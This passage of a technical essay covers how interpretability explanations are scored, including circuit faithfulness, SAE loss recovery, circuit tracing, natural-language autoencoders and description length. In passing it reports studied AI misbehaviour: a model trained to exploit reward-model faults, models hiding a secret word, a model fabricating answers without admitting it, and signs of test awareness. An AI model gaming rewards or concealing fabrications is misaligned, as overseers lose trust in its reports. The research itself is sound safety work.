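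To tell rival explanations apart, researchers can run experiments for which the explanations predict different results. In mice preparing to move, neurons on both sides of one brain area stay active during a delay. The activity might depend on one side alone, on either side, or on both together. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the delay ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

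### Searching until something passes

A machine that keeps proposing explanations until one passes is much less likely to fail than a person who tests one hypothesis chosen in advance. If each false explanation has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 will pass is about 92%. Testing on fresh data would rule out most of the lucky ones, but it wouldn't rule out a rival that passes on all the data, like most of the XOR placements, or a map trained on the same names that appear in the test.

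This gets worse if an agent may try a more flexible map whenever a claim fails, because its search will tend towards maps that contain the answers. Fixing the kind of map before the search begins, or penalizing complexity, would prevent this. To pass, a claim should also have to hold on new names, or whatever corresponds to them in the task.

After an agent finds an explanation that passes, it should also use the same method to look for an incompatible one. If an incompatible explanation also passes, the test hasn't identified the mechanism. The agent can then design a swap for which the two explanations predict different outcomes, or report only what they share. Finding no such explanation is much weaker evidence, because even the XOR networks with five neurons per layer had hundreds of thousands of interpretations, and an agent working on a language model could try only a tiny fraction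 of the candidates.

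## Running the model on the explained parts alone

Causal scrubbing scores a hypothesis by how much performance remains after every replacement the hypothesis permits. Researchers more often use a simpler test, in which they remove whatever the explanation leaves out, run the rest of the model, and compare its performance with the original model's. They call the result *performance recovery*. Measuring it takes little more than running the altered model on some text, so an automated system can do it for every explanation it produces, but the resulting percentage is hard to interpret.

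### The baseline sets the scale

An SAE should account for everything the model represents at one layer, so researchers score it on the model's average loss in predicting the next token. They measure the loss of the original model, the loss when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activations, and the loss when they wipe those activations out. The *loss recovered* is the share of the damage that the SAE avoids:

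$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

A circuit accounts for only one task, so researchers use a task score $F$ instead. *Circuit faithfulness* is the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, where $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. In Wang and colleagues' name task, $F$ is the average margin by which the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Their circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

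Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and its loss is 3.35 when it runs on the explained part alone. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10, the explanation recovers $(10-3.35)/(10-3)=95\%$. If the researcher sets the activations to their average instead, the loss might rise only to 4. The same explanation then recovers $(4-3.35)/(4-3)=65\%$.

The higher figure is easy to reach because a loss of 10 is close to random guessing, which has a loss of about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens are equally likely. A stand-in that used only word frequencies might have a loss of 7, which would recover 43%.

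*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter scale, the amount of compute needed to train a model to the same loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.2 (an invented figure), the extra 0.35 in the example would make the model equivalent to one trained with $10^{-1.75}$, or just under 2%, of the original compute.

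The OpenAI researchers applied both scales to their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 in 2024. It recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zeroed activations, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even that overstates how much of GPT-4 the SAE explains, because the SAE replaced the activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and the other layers ran unchanged. The problem grows with model size, as larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents.

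### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The ratio for circuits doesn't include an ablated loss, but the choice of ablation still matters because the researcher has to replace the parts outside the circuit with something. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that go into such a test, including whether to ablate a head's whole output or only its connections to particular later parts, which values to substitute, and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same set of choices.

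They then retested the name circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. With the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and so did substituting values from single sentences instead of averages. Across the combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A researcher who started with a different reasonable method might have included different parts in the circuit.

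The score also depends on whether you average the margins first or score each sentence and then average the scores. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score on the real circuit by scoring each sentence first, and some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some inputs and undershoots on others.

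The clearest case is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a written program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection doesn't have to be in the circuit. Replacing them with zeros destroys the position information, so under that test the connection has to be included. Three automated search methods had appeared to miss parts of the true circuit, but they had used or approximated substitution from another input, while the reference circuit was based on zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same substitution for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

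They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. For the name sentences, a circuit tested by ablating to zero must include the parts that make the model output a name at all, while one tested by ablating to an average over similar sentences only needs the parts that choose between names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, and an automated search that maximises the score will find a circuit for whichever task the ablation implies. Some methods that split a network's parameters into components let an adversary choose the ablation, as described in the section on comparing rival decompositions.

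### Fixing the performance and measuring the size

Any circuit can reach a high score if it includes enough of the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the performance and compared circuit sizes. They also forced most weights to stay at zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

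They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest parts that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average value over the training text. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. At a given loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

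One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the earliest MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, so the model produces the matching mark.

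The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes, which is better evidence than a recovery score. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error in the sparse model, which closed a flat list with two brackets.

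Gao and colleagues' experience with ablation supports Miller and colleagues' warning. In their early experiments, patching in values from a paired prompt gave better scores than using averages, but the circuits were unsatisfying. One task depends on whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing the irrelevant parts with values from random training text, as causal scrubbing requires, made the test much harder to pass than replacing them with averages. The 2025 results use averages, and Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing. They also fitted a scale and a shift to each pruned model's outputs before scoring it, and they are unsure whether that is principled.

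*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models passed the paper's two checks for whether a weight has its own explanation, far more than in dense models.

Sparse training makes the units fit the network by changing the network, so it provides little direct evidence about the models people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones of similar ability, and OpenAI's researchers don't expect them to match frontier models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output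 the other type. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect.

### Error terms that make the match exact

Some methods add back whatever they fail to explain, so that the explained model matches the original exactly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known one, which begins with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these latents gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers.

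When run on its own, the replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy words didn't inflate the figure.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. It includes *error terms*, which equal each MLP's real output minus the latents' reconstruction, and it fixes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. If an MLP outputs 10 and the latents reconstruct 7, the error term is 3 and the sum is exact. The sum would also be exact if the latents reconstructed 2 and the error term were 8, so the match is no evidence that the latents explain the MLP's output. If, in the first case, a change inside the model moves the real output to 14 and the latents' reconstruction to 8, the error term is still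 3, so the local model gives 11 instead of 14.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and they report how much of each explanation depends on error terms. Their graphs show how latents, input tokens and error terms influence each other and the output. An error term has no inputs, so its cause can't be traced. The *completeness score* measures the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The *replacement score* is stricter and measures the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt rather than from an error term. In graphs that they present as representative, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

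The replacement scores are lower because losses multiply along a path. In another example, paths through the graph averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Keeping 80% at each of 2.3 steps leaves about 60%, and keeping 78% at each of 3.7 steps leaves about 40%. Both figures are close to the measured scores.

Researchers prune the graphs before people read them, so the graphs people read cover less than the full ones. At the default pruning setting, one graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a version with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87.

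Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is the whole induction mechanism. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library based on the same method, also includes error terms in its graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper on the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

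### What the missing part could contain

A high score isn't necessarily reassuring, because explanations tend to be worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The researchers suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text.

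Averages also give rare behaviour almost no weight. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in 100,000, and leaving out the mechanism responsible raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. In the earlier example, where the original and ablated losses differ by 7, an explanation could recover 99.99% of that difference and still omit 14 such mechanisms.

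In the debate that followed *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to develop causal scrubbing, argued that when an explanation accounts for only a small share of a model's training compute, some decompositions will look good enough while the unexplained remainder could contain anything. John Wentworth suggested that recovering 99% of the loss is a reasonable everyday standard, which researchers could reach by repeatedly investigating whatever is left over. Rohin Shah replied that researchers had tried this, and that circuits which recover 99% have to include a large fraction of the model. He guessed that this is because the networks themselves are messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods.

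Shah and Sam Marks both doubted that useful work needs 99%. Marks's example is a classifier for whether a model believes a statement. On any labelled data people can produce, the signals for "this is true" and "people think this is true" may coincide. A rough idea of which latents depend on social reasoning might be enough to separate the two. He cited a study of an image model in which researchers removed the attention heads that seemed to respond to misleading cues, such as the location of a photograph, and got a better classifier without better labels.

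Greenblatt thought the task was probably easy enough that the model could still do it with much of the network removed. On harder tasks, he expected a researcher to find perhaps 30,000 latents that look somewhat like truth, with no clear way to tell which ones really represent it.

Marks's reply works for claims that researchers can test separately. If a classifier built from ten latents does well on new cases, the unexplained remainder of the model doesn't count against it. The reply doesn't help with claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no mechanism for deceiving its users", because the mechanism could be in the part the explanation omits. Shah was pessimistic about using interpretability to rule out dangers.

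### High recovery with the wrong units

Both decompositions of the two-neuron network recovered its output exactly, although one was needlessly complicated. The 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues mentions a more extreme case in a footnote. With unlimited latents, an SAE could assign a separate latent to every possible activation and switch on exactly one at a time. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and recover 100% of the loss, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to explain.

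Lucius Bushnaq described a less artificial version in the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. In his example, a model draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into 50 numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Replacing the activations with these latents could preserve nearly every drawing in the test set. But the later layers contain no giraffe concept. If someone set the 50 numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one, and nothing in a dictionary of familiar animals would lead us to expect that.

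Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models perform a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A dictionary with limited space doesn't have room for 1,000 animal latents, so it may do better to learn the 50 underlying numbers. This is a fair defence of small dictionaries, but the pressure to save space weakens as dictionaries grow, and growth also raises recovery.

Measurements by Ameisen and colleagues give some support to this worry. Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often. To compare mechanisms, the researchers changed the same internal state in the original and local replacement models and tracked the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. On this test, larger transcoders did slightly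 worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size.

The cross-layer design can also replace one mechanism with another. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer, so its graph showed no such loop. If the original model contains the loop, the cross-layer transcoder's graph is less accurate on this point, despite its better replacement score.

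## Rebuilding activations from a text description

SAEs and transcoders can describe an activation only with the latents in their dictionaries. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that uses English instead, called a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA). One language model writes a description of an activation, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. NLAs are among the tools that did not help predictors on CHIVE, which is a reason to examine what a good rebuild proves.

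### Training the two models

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to explain. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat h(z)$ of the same size as $h$. Training minimises

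$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert_2^2\big],$$

averaged over activations from ordinary text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for each one. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

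The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect rebuild. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require $z$ to be readable or related to $h$. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting style.

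### Words instead of a dictionary

One of Anthropic's audits shows the advantage of having no fixed list of features. The audited model had been trained to exploit known faults in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An SAE trained on general text had latents for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. Descriptions from an NLA trained on equally general text included that idea, and sometimes the name of the invented study from which the model had learned it. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so this knowledge was already in its weights, and the activation may only have triggered its recall.

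Rebuilding also provides a check that needs no units, since it measures the distance between the original activation vector and the rebuilt one. However, the two models train together, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

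*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the text depends on the vector. The researchers combined activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to NLAs for four open models. No text had produced these vectors, so the verbalizer had no passage to summarise. When the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the target word ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted word.

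### True and false descriptions of one activation

Rebuilding the activation might still fail to distinguish a true description from a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The test treated the verbalizer's description of an activation as true and compared it with alternatives. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test selected the description whose vector was closer to the real activation.

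The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won only 56% to 64% of the time against fluent copies in which another model had made one, two or four claims false. Guessing would give 50%. Against copies with one false claim, it won 60% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%, over 35 conversations).

In one conversation, the description contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The false copy replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else. The table shows the average increase in the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation after such changes.

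| Change to the description | Increase in error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Replace it with a description of another activation | 23.86 |
| Paraphrase it lightly, keeping every claim | 1.78 |
| Make one claim false | 0.06 |
| Swap one word for another at random | 0.05 |

A true description in different words therefore did worse than a false one in nearly the same words. This happens because the reconstructor's output is already about 22 degrees from the real activation, and a one-word edit moves that output by only about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore roughly $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$ degrees.

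These angles also show how much training penalizes each kind of mistake. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, or about 0.146 at 22 degrees. One false claim adds about 0.0008 to this error, while a description of a different activation adds about 0.46. Training therefore penalizes confusing two activations nearly 600 times as much as getting one detail wrong.

A false detail in a description can mislead the reader while improving the rebuilt activation. Anthropic's NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. If the verbalizer tends to name that chronicle whenever a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the topic and rebuild the activation more accurately.

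Denamganaï's comparison favored the check in one way, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the test used the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But it may also have underrated the check, because it assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that such descriptions are often false. In the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, with the highest figure for Qwen2.5-7B. If an edit replaced one false claim with another, neither version was correct, which would pull the result towards 50% however good the check was.

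### Better rebuilds, worse descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the rebuild more than losing a false one, but the effect was noisy. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults both became more common as the rebuild improved. The descriptions also became more informative. A model given only the description got better at answering questions about the source.

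In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but these two end in "ell", as the real name does, so they may still have helped the reconstructor.

The summaries an NLA starts training from affect its truthfulness much more than its score. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who trained one NLA from sensible summaries and another from implausible ones. The two NLAs explained 0.70 and 0.68 of the variance, but a judge rated 7.6% of the first one's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

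The objective can also fail to reward true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "it lies on the horizontal axis" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected squared error as with no description. Lek and colleagues propose a variant, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise. If the noisy copy leaves open whether the activation points right or up, the word "horizontal" settles it and is rewarded. In their tests, this kept most of the gain in information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Flow-NLA still rewards prediction, though, so it can reward a false statement that helps the reconstructor.

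Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured whether better rebuilds help an auditor. Working with the small model Qwen3-8B, they built three tests:

- **Latent knowledge.** The NLA should reveal a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B guessed these better from the descriptions than from the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking.
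- **Hint influence.** A mark stands beside the right answer to 30 questions and beside a wrong answer to the next. For 438 errors that the mark caused and 438 that it didn't, a judge reads a description and estimates which kind of error it was.
- **Fabrication.** In 62 clerical tasks, a broken tool makes the answer impossible to find. When Qwen invents one and doesn't admit it, the judge looks for signs in the description that the model represents the answer as made up. Honest transcripts triggered this about 1% of the time.

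The fabrication results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs. Every other score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the hint score stopped improving, and the scores fell for the historical period and for an extra test of whether descriptions mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The rebuilt activations kept improving throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to an auditor are replaced by details that help more with rebuilding the activations.

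A verbalizer can make activations easier to rebuild by copying source text into its description. When the verbalizer could read activations from 12 consecutive positions, its longest verbatim quotation from the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 normally. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA.

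The researchers also tried rewarding accurate claims, using a judge that checked each one against the source text and its likely continuations. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities, while the one trained with this reward mentioned a "university setting". Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness.

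### Identifying a state and explaining it

The false claims so far have been about the text the model was reading, and anyone with the transcript can check those. Auditors are usually more interested in what the model is doing with that text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the rebuild can't test such claims even in principle. In their example, a description lists words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says its purpose is to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the purpose wouldn't make the rebuild worse, and neither would replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how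 a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

This is a limiting case, since words about a state's role usually move the rebuilt vector somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that fact to steer the model. They edited a description, rebuilt both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation:

$$h \to h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z_{\text{original}}).$$

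Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, the model dropped "rabbit", and the edit succeeded about half the time. In another case, the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The second result is stronger because the edit contained nothing about odd numbers.

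Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show the states affect the output. But they argue that this evidence comes from the intervention, not from the rebuild score, which would have been just as high for a wrong description that pointed to the same region. They also doubt that the second result shows a "belief" about rewards, since a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

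### What a good rebuild supports

An accurately rebuilt activation is evidence that the description as a whole distinguishes it from most other activations. Readers can reasonably trust the description's general topic, particularly when it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were more often true, and that claims about themes were more reliable than names or quotations. They recommend using natural language autoencoders to generate hypotheses. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which suggests a stronger interpretation.

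This kind of evidence is useful for comparing two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took copies of a model, each trained to hide a secret word, and subtracted the original's activation from each copy's. The NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the copies. The NLA did less well on broader changes, when an agent had to work out what was wrong with models trained on harmful advice. The agent's reports averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the NLA, 1.80 when it could only question the models, 3.18 with activation oracles, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre of a text, and the agent mistook that recurring label for the main finding.

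Each sentence in a description needs its own test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately and scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained with the verbalizer. Denamganaï's results suggest also testing a rival sentence that is just as specific but makes a different claim. If the reconstruction is equally good with either sentence, it gives no reason to believe the original.

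To check a sentence about what a state does, the researcher has to change the state in the original model and compare the result with the one expected under each explanation. If the state in Šekrst and Geld's example softens bad news, suppressing it should make bad news blunter. If it estimates the reader's social class, suppressing it should make the model adapt less to different readers.

The hardest sentences to test are about beliefs, such as "the model thinks this is a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions like this were more common on test prompts than in real use, and less common when the test prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need prompts for which they predict different results, such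 as an artificial-looking request that the model has good reason to think is real.

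## Measuring an explanation in bits

The score for a rebuilt activation doesn't depend on how long the description is, and the other checks so far mostly leave out length too. The exception was the bit count for the two-neuron network, which used a crude code, but the principle is general.

### Why a real pattern shortens the total

The principle is *minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarise it as the idea that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. The oldest way to measure this is the *two-part code*. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$, the total is

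$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis, so it covers whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) uses curve fitting as an example. A curve with enough coefficients passes through every point, but the coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits, but its errors are large and take many bits to list. The total number of bits is usually smallest for a curve in between.

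In the best code, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. With no hypothesis, a sequence of 10,000 zeros and ones takes 10,000 bits, one per symbol. Suppose that exactly a fifth of the symbols are ones. Stating the number of ones takes about 13 bits, because it could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Each 1 then takes 2.3 bits and each 0 takes 0.3, an average of 0.72 bits per symbol, so the total falls to about 7,233 bits.

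Now suppose the sequence comes from tossing a fair coin and happens to contain 5,060 ones. The hypothesis that ones are slightly more common also takes 13 bits to state, but it saves only about one bit on the data. The total rises to 10,012 bits because the spurious pattern takes more bits to state than it saves.

Grünwald shows that, for any code, the chance of shortening a random sequence by more than $k$ bits is below $2^{-k}$, because there are few short descriptions. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. The guarantee holds only if someone chooses the code before seeing the data, because afterwards they could design a code that describes the sequence as "1". In the same way, an AI agent that invents its notation after finding an explanation can make any explanation look short.

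### The code length of an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, using the SAE's latents as the message. For each token, the sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ latents are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, then

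$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The term $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to identify a latent in the dictionary, and $B$ is the numerical precision of the strengths. To set $B$, Ayonrinde and colleagues typically round the strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds a limit they chose beforehand.

One public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, with about 65 active on each token. Identifying an active latent takes about 14.6 bits, and giving its strength takes another 7, so describing an activation takes $65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405$ bits. Sending the activation's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

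Much of this saving comes from the SAE's errors, since it explains only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. A code for the raw numbers that could also miss 7% of the variance would need about 1.9 bits per number, or 1,470 in total, if the numbers were independent and followed bell curves of equal width. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the order of the 65 addresses carries no information and a code that ignores it saves about 300 bits. On these assumptions, the SAE shortens the message by about a quarter rather than three-quarters, and correlations between the raw numbers would shrink the gap further.

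### Why the best dictionary has an intermediate size

A larger dictionary can reach the same error with fewer active latents, but it makes every address longer. In the GPT-2 example, going from 65 active latents to 64 shortens the message only if the dictionary grows by less than about 26%. The extreme case is the lookup table from the discussion of recovery scores, here with one entry for every possible input. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the researchers trained this SAE on sequences of 128, so an address takes about 1,999 bits. *Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for this case because it multiplies the address by the 7 bits of precision. Its own formula adds them, which gives 2,006. Either way, the lookup table's message is longer than the SAE's 1,405 bits.

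But most of those sequences never occur. A dictionary with one entry for each activation in a sample of a million tokens would need addresses of only 20 bits. By the formula alone, this lookup table would take far fewer bits than the ordinary SAE. It takes more once the total includes the dictionary, which the friend also needs. The dictionary adds 7 bits for each of its numbers, divided over the million tokens.

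| What the sender uses | Message per token | Dictionary per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 134 | 1,539 |
| One entry per activation | 27 | 5,376 | 5,403 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the bit count because its share becomes negligible with enough data. That is reasonable for a fixed dictionary, but not for one that grows with the data. To guard against memorisation, they instead measure the error on examples the SAE didn't see in training.

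They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes on the images and compared the code lengths of those that reached the same error. Small dictionaries learned dots and fragments and needed many of them for each digit. The largest learned something close to whole digits and used few latents at a time, but each active latent took more bits to identify. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest code. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it describes a set of images rather than what a network computes.

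Code length and sparsity can also favour different units. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary with one latent for each has 0.20 active latents per input on average. Adding a third latent for A and B together lowers this to 0.19, because one latent then fires where two did before. A sparsity penalty always favours the third latent. However, stating which latents are active takes 0.954 bits with three latents and 0.938 with two. If A and B usually occur together, say in 8% of inputs, the third latent shortens the code to 0.685 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using this comparison of code lengths to decide when a combined latent is worth having.

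### Comparing different kinds of unit

A fair comparison between kinds of unit has to include every cost. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compared SAE latents with *blocks*, small groups of directions that switch on together. If $k$ of $G$ blocks are active, the cost of describing an activation $x$ is

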